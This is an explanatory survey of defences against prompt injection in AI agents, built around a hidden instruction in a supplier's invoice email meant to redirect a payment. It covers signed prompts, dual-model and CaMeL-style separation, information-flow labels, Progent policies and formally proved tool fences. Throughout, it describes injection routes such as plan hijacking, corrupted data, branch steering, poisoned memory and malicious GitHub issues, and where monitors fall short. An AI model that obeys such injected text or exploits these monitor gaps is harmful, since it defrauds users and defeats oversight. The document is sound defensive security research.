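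None of Suo's attacks succeeded with GPT-4 or a smaller fine-tuned model. However, the tests covered only the command "delete", in several languages and phrasings, and Suo doesn't report how many commands they included. The smaller model also carried out only 73% of users' genuine commands in the multilingual group. The method would not stop the invoice fraud, because the employee's genuine payment request would carry the secret word and the attacker needs to change only the account number.

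*FATH* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) puts secrets in the model's output as well. For each request, code generates five new tags. Two enclose the user's instruction and the outside text, and the other three label the model's reasoning, its answer to the user and any other answers. The prompt directs the model to respond to every instruction it finds, but to put only its answer to the user inside the tags reserved for that answer. Code then extracts that answer and discards everything else. This avoids asking the model to ignore text, a request that an injected instruction can contradict.

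The researchers designed attacks specifically against FATH and tested them on 100 tasks for each of three attacker goals. None succeeded against GPT-3.5, but 26% to 34% succeeded against Llama 3 8B, compared with 60% to 98% for attacks on the undefended model. Neither model failed in 510 further cases involving the misuse of tools. When there was no attack, FATH lowered the quality of answers, as scored by GPT-3.5, from 8.3 to 6.7 out of ten for Llama and from 7.9 to 6.9 for GPT-3.5.

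The attackers never learned the tags in these tests. But the Llama model had the tags in its prompt and put the attacker's answer inside the authorised ones, so the extraction code found the correct tag and passed the answer on.

### A worked example: checking a keyed hash

Cryptography can make a mark practically impossible to forge without the key. Suppose the company's server holds a secret key, K. An employee logs in and asks the assistant to pay this month's invoice. The server gives the text x the role r = "user" and the message number n = 41, and computes a tag:

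t = HMAC_K(r ‖ n ‖ x)

The symbol ‖ means that the server joins the items in an unambiguous way. HMAC is a standard keyed hash, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Using an ordinary hash function H, such as SHA-256, it works as follows:

HMAC_K(m) = H((K ⊕ a) ‖ H((K ⊕ b) ‖ m))

Here m is the message, a and b are fixed constants, and ⊕ combines two strings bit by bit. The server first pads K to the right length. Changing a single character of the message gives an unrelated tag, and nobody can feasibly compute the correct tag without K.

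Before any text enters the prompt, ordinary code recomputes the tag and compares it with the one attached. It also checks that the message number matches the expected value, because otherwise an attacker could resend an old request with its valid tag.

| Text that arrives | Role claimed | Tag attached | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employee's request | user | t | accepted |
| The request with the supplier's name changed | user | t | rejected |
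| The attacker's email | user | t, copied from the request | rejected |
| A request from last month | user | its own old tag | rejected, wrong number |
| The attacker's email | email | a new tag from the server | accepted |

The last row is correct because the server did receive that email and labelled it as an email. The tag proves that someone with the key attached this role to exactly this text. Combined with the login, it shows that the request came from the employee's account and that nobody has altered it since. It can't show that the employee wrote every word, because the employee may have pasted some from elsewhere.

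Once the code has accepted the email, the hidden sentence goes into the prompt with an accurate label beside it. The model predicts its next token from the whole prompt, and the hash plays no part in that prediction. The model may have learned to ignore instructions in text with that label, or it may follow them. Code can determine whether a tag is valid every time, but researchers can only estimate how often a model will obey the label.

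Neelou and colleagues apply similar hashes to an almost identical invoice attack. In their plan, the hash gives investigators a reliable record of each request. A separate rule would keep the money in the account by letting the agent read invoices but not schedule payments. They report no tests of the design.

### Signed prompts

A digital signature works like a keyed hash but uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so the component that checks signatures can't create them. In *Prompt Fencing*, Peh (2025) signs each segment of a prompt together with its type, source, time and trust rating. A gateway checks the signatures before the prompt reaches the model and rejects the whole prompt if one fails. Signing and checking took about 2.2 milliseconds per request. Current models aren't trained on these "fences", so Peh adds instructions never to follow commands in an untrusted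 segment.

Peh tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on restaurant reviews, some of which contained an instruction to output an absurdly high rating. Without fences, 260 of 300 attacks succeeded, but none did when the prompt included fences and the added instructions.

Even if these were 300 independent attempts, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1%. The attempts were also closely related and had one goal, so they are weak evidence about other attacks. More importantly, the test doesn't show whether signatures help, because none of the attacks tried to forge a fence. Every signature was valid, and the models stopped the attacks by following the added instructions. Unsigned fences with the same instructions might have done equally well, but Peh didn't test them. Only one separate case tested the signatures, and in it the gateway rejected a forged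 fence.

Peh acknowledges that "Fencing addresses authentication but not interpretation", and looks to future models trained on fences to obey them better. That training would make the method similar to StruQ with signatures added.

### Attempts to enforce the mark

Some designs try to enforce the mark through code or the model's architecture, and the papers describing several of them report complete protection. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) attaches to every token a keyed hash computed from the token, its trust level and its position. The design then restricts attention between tokens by setting the score of each blocked connection to minus infinity, which gives it a weight of exactly zero.

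Gupta offers a proof that less trusted tokens can't influence more trusted ones, but the formula in the paper blocks influence in the opposite direction. It stops an email token from drawing on the system prompt, but lets a system prompt token draw on the email. Even if the formula were corrected, an injected instruction could still influence the assistant's reply, because the reply has to draw on the email to summarise it.

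Gupta reports that none of 346 attack prompts succeeded, but many of these were jailbreaks rather than indirect injections. The claim of no false positives is based on only ten categories of harmless tasks. The design also increased response time from 4.4 to 9.2 seconds.

Alam and colleagues label each part of a prompt with its source and rank, and a gateway then decides whether to let the prompt through. In their test, the gateway intercepted all 100 attacks and none of the 50 harmless requests. But it decides by searching the lower-ranked text for forbidden phrases and imitations of privileged roles, so it is a filter that also takes the source into account. The researchers wrote the test themselves, and the one attack they print contains a phrase they also list as an example of what the gateway searches for. They warn that the result doesn't guarantee robustness.

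Rajagopalan and Rao move the check to the point where the agent uses a tool. Each step that the agent proposes becomes a signed record, which they call an authenticated prompt. It contains the signature of the step before it and a policy stating what the agent may access. Each new policy keeps only the permissions that the earlier step, the tool and the organisation all allow:

P_new = P_parent ∩ P_tool ∩ P_organisation

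Permissions can therefore shrink from step to step but never grow. Code checks both the signature and the policy before the tool runs.

Their "authenticated context" protects the agent's memory with a chain of hashes:

Hₙ₊₁ = SHA-256(Hₙ ‖ signature ‖ result)

Each hash depends on the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. But the chain can't show that an email was hostile when it arrived, because the email tool did return that text.

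Rajagopalan, who works for the security vendor MACAW, and Rao report 100% detection and no false positives across six categories of attack. They describe one representative attack in each category and don't say how many cases they ran, so the percentage is weak evidence of how often the system would fail. For attacks that rephrase a forbidden request, the system relies on a language model to score how far a step has drifted from the user's intent. They call that score advisory in one table and list its guarantee as cryptographic in another.

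The agent also signs its own steps. If the supplier's email leads the model to propose a payment to the attacker, the agent's software signs that proposal with a genuine key. The signature passes, and the payment will go through unless the policy forbids that account. Rajagopalan and Rao accept that their mechanisms "do not verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions".

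## The case for keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans

Even an accurate label may not stop the assistant from following the sentence hidden in the supplier's email, because the model that reads the email also decides what to do next. Another family of defences splits that work between two models. A planner reads the employee's request and decides which tools to call, while a separate model reads the email. The attacker's text never reaches the planner, so it can't change the plan.

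In an ordinary agent, the model M chooses each tool call after reading the request u and all the tool results so far:

next call = M(u, r₁, …, rᵢ)

An email is one of those results, so its author can influence every later call. Suppose a planner instead writes a complete plan π from the request alone, and ordinary code then works out each call from the plan:

π = M(u), then next call = π(r₁, …, rᵢ)

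The attacker still controls some of the results but can't change the plan π, so can only cause calls that the plan already contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, after an older protection for ordinary programs. Under the paper's definition, the plan may depend on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions.

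Keeping untrusted text away from the planner protects against injections with new wordings, even if the planner would follow every injection it received. But it offers no protection if an employee pastes an outsider's text into the request.

The planner also has to decide what to do without looking at the email. It can do this for many tasks, since the steps for paying an invoice, for example, are the same whatever the amount. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant should ever let untrusted data determine which actions it takes or their order.

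### Willison's dual-model pattern

Some model still has to read untrusted text such as email. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design with two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. The controller runs the tools and carries data between the models.

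Willison's worked example is an email summary, but an invoice payment would work the same way. The privileged model issues a request for the supplier's latest invoice email. The controller fetches the email, stores its text as $VAR1 and passes only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then issues a request for the amount and account number in $VAR1. The controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the answer as $VAR2. Finally, the privileged model, which has handled only variable names, issues a payment request using $VAR2, and the controller fills in the real values when it calls the payment tool.

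Willison assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment. A hostile email could make the model write out a new injection, so its answers are as dangerous as the email itself. The controller must therefore never pass the quarantined model's free text to the privileged model. Willison allows one exception, for answers that code can check completely. If the quarantined model has to sort emails into "invoice" and "other", the controller can confirm that the answer is one of those two words and pass it on.

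The controller also has to restrict what it shows the user, because a summary might contain a link or image whose address encodes private data, and just displaying such an image can send the data to an attacker. Willison would therefore limit links and images to approved sites. He called his proposal "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model would undo the protection.

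Even a looser separation can stop many attacks. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, collected 649 attacks that had succeeded against a single agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They divided the work between an agent that read the content and an agent that acted, with different tools for each, and only two of the attacks still succeeded. When they made the output follow a fixed JSON format without dividing the work, 14% succeeded. The two measures together stopped them all. However, the attacks were chosen because they had worked against a single agent, so the result can't show how well the divided system would withstand attacks designed for it.

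### Hijacking the plan and corrupting the data

The dual-model pattern has a gap that Willison did not notice at first. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, credits researchers at Google DeepMind with finding it. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans to find the notes, extract the name and address, fetch the document and send it. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to this plan, but can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The assistant then follows the plan as written and sends the document to the attacker.

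An attack on an agent can hijack the plan, by changing which tools the agent calls, or corrupt the data, by changing the values in calls the user wanted. Keeping untrusted text away from the model that plans prevents only the hijacking. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give an example of corrupted data in which the user asks an assistant to reply to an attacker's email. The reply is part of the plan, but a hidden instruction could lead the assistant to add confidential information to it in characters that the user can't see.

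*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with computer-checked proofs about a simplified agent. In this setting, an injection cannot add a tool call to a dual-model agent, but it can make the quarantined model quote the user's private notes in a reply that the agent then sends.

When a plan contains choices, an attacker can influence which branch the agent takes without changing the plan. For example, a plan might pay an invoice if it is due this week and otherwise save it for later, so a false due date could determine whether the invoice is paid now. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) calls this branch steering and demonstrates it on agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planner in these agents never sees the screen, so it has to write a branch in advance for everything that might appear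 there, including cookie notices. The researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The model looking at the screen reported it as a real one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site.

The more branches a plan has, the more an attacker can do this. Foerster and colleagues found that their plans for computer use averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for plans on AgentDojo.

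Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, estimated how many of AgentDojo's banking attacks belong to each kind. Of the 144 pairs of user task and attack, 97 need a tool call that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a transfer when the user only asked for a summary of recent spending. Separation alone should stop these. In the other 47, the attacker could reach their goal through calls already in the plan.

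### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", adds protection for the data. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which a security conference, IEEE SaTML, accepted for 2026. The planner turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, a language that current models write well. For the invoice request, it might write:

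```
email = find_latest_email("supplier invoice")
invoice = ask_quarantined_model(
    "Find the amount and account number", email, Invoice)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

The planner writes the whole program before anything has read the email. An interpreter, ordinary code written for CaMeL, then runs it and makes the tool calls.

The word "Invoice" in the second step is a type. It requires the quarantined model to return a numeric amount and an account number in the usual format. The interpreter rejects any other answer, so the quarantined model can't return a paragraph of instructions where the program expects a number, although it can still return the wrong number.

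The interpreter also attaches tags called capabilities to every value, recording its sources (where it came from) and its readers (who may see it). *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calendar event. Its readers are the user and the people invited, and its description counts as trusted only if the user wrote it.

Tags follow the data through the program. When the interpreter combines values x and y into a new value z, it keeps every source and only the readers that both values allow:

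sources(z) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y)

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

The amount and account number that the quarantined model produced in the example therefore still carry the email's tags. The interpreter adds these tags, so the model can't remove them by changing its wording.

Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a Python function that takes the tool's name, the arguments and their tags, and returns "allowed" or "denied" with a reason. One of CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo allows a password change only if the new password came from the user. A policy for email might check that the recipient may read everything in the message, which would keep Bob's document from going to a stranger. When a policy denies a call, the system can ask the user to approve it.

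If the program fails, the planner writes a new one. The error message could contain an attacker's words, so CaMeL censors it before the planner reads it. Garby and colleagues show that information can still leak through these retries and other side channels.

The design also benefits privacy. Extracting a number from an email is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model can be small enough to run on the user's computer. Willison points out that the company hosting the planner then sees the request but none of the emails.

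### The invoice attack in CaMeL

In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the instruction hidden in the supplier's email, and it has no payment tool. Whether the attack works depends on what the quarantined model returns and on the payment policy. The table compares CaMeL without a payment policy to CaMeL with a simple one that requires the payee's account to come from the employee or the company's supplier register.

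| What the hostile email tries to achieve | No payment policy | Payee must come from a trusted source |
|---|---|---|
| Forward the whole inbox to the attacker | fails, because the program never sends email | fails |
| Pass new instructions to the planner | fails, because the planner never sees the answer | fails |
| Replace the account number with the attacker's | the attacker receives the money | denied |
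| Raise the amount owed to the real supplier | the company overpays | the company overpays |

Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter policy, which refuses a payment if either the recipient or the amount comes from untrusted data. This would stop every attack in the table, but also the genuine payment, because the correct amount appears only in the supplier's email. The simpler policy causes a similar problem, since the program above takes the account number from the email even when nobody has tampered with the email.

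The company could have the planner look up the account in the supplier register and take only the amount from the email. A policy could then compare the amount with a purchase order or ask the employee to approve it. These measures all depend on somebody having anticipated the payment and kept the trusted records up to date.

The attacker can corrupt the data without an injection. An ordinary forged invoice, with no hidden instructions, would contain a false account number, which the quarantined model would extract correctly. AgentDojo contains a similar case, in which the user asks the agent to pay whatever a file says and the attacker replaces the file's contents. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. Garby and colleagues argue that tracking where data came from can't solve the problem, except by refusing to pay from any file. Telling a forged invoice from a genuine one requires judging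 its contents.

A plan can also be so broad that it no longer limits the attacker. In one AgentDojo task, the agent must read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. When Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on this task without policies, the planner wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool it named. The file's author could choose among the tools, and two attacks succeeded. Both stayed within the plan, which already included every tool the attacker needed.

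### CaMeL's results

CaMeL's developers report in the latest version of their paper that it completes 77% of AgentDojo's user tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. By that measure, CaMeL completes about one-twelfth fewer tasks.

Results vary with the planner. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reprints the developers' results for GPT-4o, which completed 53.6% of tasks when there was no attack and let no attacks succeed. The planner has to write a working program without seeing any of the data, and weaker models often fail to do this. When Nikolaou and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, 22 of the 97 user tasks failed because the program did not do what the user had asked. They expect stronger planners to do better.

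CaMeL also costs more to run. In its developers' tests with GPT-4o, the median task used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without the defence.

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models, GPT-5.2 and MiMo-v2.5. With CaMeL's policies on, none of the 588 attacks in completed runs succeeded, but the agent finished far fewer of the users' tasks. With the policies off, five of 622 attacks succeeded, including the two made through the overly broad program.

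The small number without policies doesn't show that corrupted data is a minor problem, because AgentDojo's attacks mostly tell an agent to take some action, which a quarantined model with no tools can't do. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would ask for a false account number instead, and these tests provide little evidence of how often that would work.

CaMeL's developers describe its security on AgentDojo as provable, and Willison called it the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. The design guarantees the planner's isolation if the code implements it correctly. Data tracking is less certain. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL has no formal proof that its tags catch every flow of information, and that its developers call such work a "crucial direction". Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the protection does not automatically extend to a group of CaMeL agents that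 give one another instructions.

Another difficulty is that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. CaMeL's developers acknowledge this and warn that people asked for approval too often may start to accept every request. Willison finds such policies hard to reason about even after two decades of work on application security, and he doubts that ordinary users can do it.

Writing the program first makes some of this checking easier, because code can examine the whole plan before the agent acts. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension to CaMeL, called CaMeLoT, that converts the program into a diagram of possible states and checks every path through it. It can enforce rules about a whole task, such as requiring a security team to confirm a problem before disconnecting a computer. CaMeL's own policies check one tool call at a time, so they can't easily require something to happen later.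 If CaMeLoT finds a path that breaks a rule, it describes the path to the planner, which tries again.

CaMeLoT could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. The other six depend on facts known only while the program runs, such as who can read a shared file at that moment.

### Six design patterns

Few companies will want to build their own interpreter, and many assistants don't need one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from universities and companies including IBM, Google and Microsoft, describe six design patterns for agents. In all six, once a model has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger an action that could do harm. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can be reliably secure with current models, so each pattern restricts the agent, some more than others.

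| Pattern | What it forbids | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | Results of actions returning to the model | Choosing from a fixed list of actions |
| Plan-then-execute | Tool results changing the list of planned calls | Using tool results to fill in the details of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads a document using harmful tools or affecting how other documents are read | Reading many documents separately and combining restricted answers |
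| Dual-model | The planner reading untrusted text, and the quarantined model using tools | Passing untrusted values along by name |
| Code-then-execute | Untrusted text changing the program | Programs that call tools and quarantined models |
| Context-minimisation | The user's prompt remaining in view when the model writes its answer | Using that prompt to choose the first action, such as a database search |

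The action-selector suits a customer service chatbot that can look up an order or open the page for changing a password. The model translates the customer's request into one of these actions and never reads the results. This makes it immune to injections in the results, but also unable to answer questions about them.

In plan-then-execute, an assistant that has to send today's schedule to the user's boss commits to reading the calendar and emailing that one person. A hostile calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the body of the email. Limiting an assistant to a few tools doesn't always make it safe. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a file assistant that can only find and move files. An attacker could still use an injection to make it find confidential files and move them to a public drive.

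Under map-reduce, that assistant would use a separate model for each file, and each model could answer only "yes" or "no". The researchers also apply it to an agent that collects the month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and reports whether it is an invoice, and ordinary code gathers the invoices. An attacker can get a hostile file included in the collection, but could have done the same by writing a realistic invoice. The hostile file can't make the agent send other files.

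CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute, which extends the dual-model pattern by having the planner write a full program. Code-then-execute alone doesn't protect the data in that program, and CaMeL adds tags and policies to it.

Context-minimisation defends against a different attacker, the user. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and include an instruction to offer a huge discount. The chatbot turns the request into a database search for current offers. The software then removes the customer's message, so the model that writes the reply receives the search and its results but not the instruction.

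Designers can combine the patterns, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications to show what designers give up with each choice. In one, an assistant answers questions from a company's databases by writing queries, and the data may contain injections. Keeping the query results away from the model protects it from those injections, and the model can still write a query and produce a chart. But it can no longer check whether the results answer the question and try a different query if they don't.

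## The case for fixed checks on what an agent may do

Keeping the supplier's email away from the planner means rebuilding the assistant around two models. The company could instead keep its assistant, let the model read the email, and assume that attackers will sometimes fool it. Ordinary code between the model and its tools would control which tool calls run. If the hidden sentence led the model to propose a payment to the attacker's account, the code would block it.

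The main advantage of fixed checks is that the company has much less to verify. Nobody can work out in advance how a language model will respond to every possible email, but a programmer can read and test a few lines of code that allow payments only to accounts in the supplier register. Those lines also catch some of the model's ordinary mistakes, which can do as much harm as an attack.

### Requirements for a runtime monitor

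Code that enforces fixed checks on an agent's actions is a runtime monitor. James Anderson set out the classical requirements for such a monitor in a 1972 report for the US Air Force. Every request must pass through the monitor, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

Agents can easily break all of these requirements. An agent with a built-in browser may fetch pages without going through the monitor. A coding agent that can write to any file might be able to change the monitor's settings. And if the monitor consults a language model before each decision, nobody can verify it, however short the rest of its code is.

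Tool calls are a convenient place for the check because code can parse them and, as *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) notes, an agent affects the outside world only through them.

The monitor also needs rules. One old rule is that data with low integrity, meaning data the system has little reason to trust, may not authorise an action that requires high trust. Under this rule, an email from outside could contribute to a summary but could not cause a payment. It is hard to tell whether the email caused a payment, though, because the model has read it together with the user's request.

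### FIDES: labels that follow the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that uses labels to enforce the integrity rule. Each piece of data has one label for trust and another that lists who may read it. The labels follow the data and combine much as CaMeL's tags do.

Before each tool call, a monitor checks the labels against two policies:

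- A consequential call, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted.
- A call that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

The policy on recipients limits what an attacker can learn from a call, but it does not stop an injection from causing one. *Flowsh* (2026) applies similar labels to agents that work through a command line, and describes a looser arrangement in which a call has to satisfy only one of the two policies. Information could then go to someone without permission to read it, but only if no untrusted text could have influenced the decision to send it.

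FIDES cannot trace which parts of a prompt influenced a model's output. It therefore gives the output the combined label of everything in the prompt, so a single untrusted email makes every later tool call untrusted. When Costa and colleagues applied their policies to an ordinary agent, it completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks, down from 98.8%.

FIDES reduces this loss by hiding untrusted data from the planner. If a tool result contains a field with a more restrictive label than the planner's prompt, FIDES stores that field and shows the planner only a variable name. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) classes both FIDES and CaMeL as implementations of Willison's dual-model pattern. But unlike CaMeL's planner, the FIDES planner works step by step and can read the trusted parts of each result.

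Sometimes the planner needs to know what an email contains. Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a calendar event if any of three emails asks for a meeting. The planner can get a yes-or-no answer from a quarantined model. A hostile email could make the answer wrong, but it can pass only one bit of information to the planner, which is too little for an instruction. A policy could therefore allow the planner to create the event based on that answer. The details of the meeting stay in a variable that the planner never opens.

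Policies can also treat each argument of a tool call separately. As in CaMeL, a payment policy could require the account number to come from a trusted source but accept an amount from an email.

### What FIDES achieved in its developers' tests

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and one of the benchmark's most effective fixed attacks. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES without its policies, and none against FIDES with them. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes in the last test, but the researchers inspected these by hand and excluded them because the policies deliberately allowed some actions, such as sending a Slack message with no link or confidential data.

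The table shows the percentage of user tasks that each agent completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The developers report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same policies. Averaged over the four environments, FIDES completed 50% of tasks, while the unprotected agent completed 84%. Many failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names, so a stronger model helped. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, up from 41%.

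The labels also partly explain why no attacks succeeded. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels covered every route the attacks would take. The test therefore shows that the policies work when the labels are right, but a company would have to label its own data without knowing where an attack might arrive.

By design, FIDES also doesn't track what an outsider could infer from the agent's choice of tools, only data that moves directly from one place to another. If an agent emails a stranger only when a bank balance is high, the email reveals something about the balance even if it is blank. Costa and colleagues argue that preventing such leaks would mean forbidding almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read a secret.

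### Progent: rules for each tool call

Progent needs no labels on data. Its monitor compares each tool call with a list of rules about tool names and arguments. For the invoice, a rule might be:

```
allow send_money
when account in supplier_register and amount <= 5000
```

Rules can also forbid calls, and the monitor applies those rules first. If a call matches no rule, the monitor blocks it and returns an error message so the agent can try something else.

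A company can write a few permanent rules like this one, but it can't write a separate set for every request an employee might make. Progent has a language model write the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything from outside.

In the developers' main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, so the agent needs permission to read the inbox and post a message. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The list and the injection both arrive in emails and lead to requests for more permissions.

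Progent handles this by treating increases and reductions in permissions differently. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. When the language model proposes a new policy P′, Progent applies it automatically only if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

This means P′ allows nothing that P did not. An SMT solver, a program that can settle such logical questions, checks the condition. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting that accepts or refuses all such changes. An injection might fool the model that writes the policy, but it cannot add a permission without approval.

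Shi and colleagues report that 39.9% of AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark for agents, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

The researchers set Progent to approve every increase in permissions during these tests, to represent a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the low rates depended on the language model writing sensible policies. On AgentDojo, the first policy alone cut attack success to 2.5%. When a person reviewed that policy and every later increase, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes needed a review.

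Progent's guarantee prevents permissions from growing, but they may be wrong from the start. Suppose the employee's request contains no account number and the first policy allows payments to any account. After reading the hostile email, the language model might restrict payments to the attacker's account. Because this narrows the permissions, Progent would apply it without approval. A permanent rule about the supplier register would prevent the payment, because policies written for a single task can't override permanent rules.

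Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that need no extra permission, such as persuading an agent to choose the attacker's product from several valid options. Progent does not check the agent's written answers either.

### The fence and the agent that never obeys

A fence is simpler than either system. The monitor keeps a set C of tools that the agent may use. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes a fixed set R:

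C becomes C \ R

It then refuses any call to a tool outside C. Nobody has to label individual fields or write rules for each request.

Brijesh Dongol of the University of Surrey analyses fences in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (November 2026). In one example, Alice's assistant looks up her account number and then reads an email to summarise it. The email contains a hidden instruction to fetch a web address with the account number in it, which would give the number to the attacker. If the monitor withdraws the fetch tool when the assistant reads the email, the model can still propose the call, but the call will not run.

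Proving that a fixed check works requires a definition of security that useful agents can meet. One traditional definition is noninterference, which for private data means that nothing an outsider sees may depend on the user's secrets. Dongol considers this too strict for agents. Alice may want her assistant to send her availability to anyone who asks for a meeting, and noninterference would forbid that. Counting every obeyed injection as a failure would also be misleading, because an attacker who tricks the assistant into sending Alice's calendar could have obtained it with an ordinary meeting request.

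Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent, which follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted content. Suppose an outsider can send some message that makes an agent behave visibly differently depending on whether a secret is s₁ or s₂. The agent then leaks the difference between s₁ and s₂. The real agent is relatively secure if, for every such pair,

real agent leaks (s₁, s₂) ⟹ reference agent leaks (s₁, s₂)

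The outsider may send the reference agent a different message. The calendar assistant therefore passes, because a real meeting request makes the reference agent reveal the same calendar. If the assistant also holds a password reset code and an injection makes it send that code, it fails, because no message would make the reference agent send the code.

The definition can be too permissive. For example, an assistant's job might be to tell outsiders whether they have guessed a secret number correctly. If an injection makes it reveal the number, the assistant still counts as relatively secure, because a suitable guess could distinguish any two numbers. But the outsider learns in one message what might otherwise have taken thousands of guesses. Dongol therefore also defines a stricter version, in which the reference agent's input must not depend on the secret.

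### What the fence theorem guarantees

Dongol proves that a fence makes an agent relatively secure whatever its plan and however gullible its model, under these conditions:

- The planner fixes the plan before the agent reads untrusted content, and ordinary code carries it out.
- Every tool call and every untrusted read goes through the monitor.
- Each injection causes a single tool call, and the fence covers every tool that an injection could call.
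- The monitor never gives those tools back.
- The moments at which the model obeys follow a schedule that does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of the agent's messages, but not their timing or the calls that the monitor refuses.

The limit of one call per injection matters because an injection that could run a small program inside the agent might take a variable the plan was already going to send and overwrite it with a secret. The fence would not stop the message, since sending it would be part of the plan.

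Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the theorem and Dongol's other results, which take up about 31,600 lines. Claude models generated the proofs.

The theorem covers only leaks of information. A fence on the payment tool would block a payment to the attacker's account, but relative security does not measure that benefit because the payment need not reveal any secret. The theorem also excludes agents that choose each step as they go, like the assistant in the original invoice example, because they have no fixed plan for a reference agent to follow.

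A fence on payments would also stop the company from paying the genuine invoice, since the assistant has to read the email first. Dongol shows the same drawback in a model of a reported attack on an agent connected to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A user asked the agent to look at the open issues in a public project. An attacker had written an issue with instructions to publish the user's private information in a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Withdrawing the pull request tool after the agent reads the first issue would prevent the leak, but it would also prevent the agent from proposing a fix for any of the issues.

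Relative security doesn't measure this loss of utility, because the reference agent has the same monitor and loses the same tools. A monitor that refuses every call is relatively secure, so developers have to measure utility separately.

### The timing of a fence and the scope of an approval

A model may obey an injection any time after reading it, so the order of steps matters. Dongol compares three plans in which the agent loses its tool for sending messages at different points.

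| Order of steps | What an injection can do |
|---|---|
| Read the email, read a secret, withdraw the tool | send the secret before the tool goes |
| Read the email, withdraw the tool, read a secret | send private data already in the agent's memory |
| Withdraw the tool, then read the email | send nothing |

An automatic fence has to meet the same condition, so the monitor must withdraw the tools before it passes the email to the model. If a new request from the user later restores a tool while the email is still in the prompt, the model may follow instructions in the email. A fresh session avoids this only if nothing from the email carries over. In a 2024 attack on ChatGPT, hostile content planted an instruction in the chatbot's long-term memory, and ChatGPT loaded it into later conversations. A monitor would have to treat that memory as untrusted content.

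Approvals let an agent use a tool after reading an email, but an injection can exploit an approval that isn't tied to a specific message. Suppose Alice approves a reply and the monitor then allows the next message, whatever it contains. An injection can make the agent send private data first, which uses up her approval, and the monitor then blocks the reply she wanted. A limit on the number of messages has the same weakness, because an injected message can use up the allowance.

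When Alice approves the exact message, an injected call gets through only if it is identical to her reply. For the invoice, this means she approves a particular amount and account, not just "a payment". Dongol proves that approving the exact call prevents leaks through the contents or order of messages, provided the model eventually stops obeying injections. A small leak through timing remains. If private data happens to match the approved reply, the injected copy may go out slightly early, and an attacker who measures the delay could notice.

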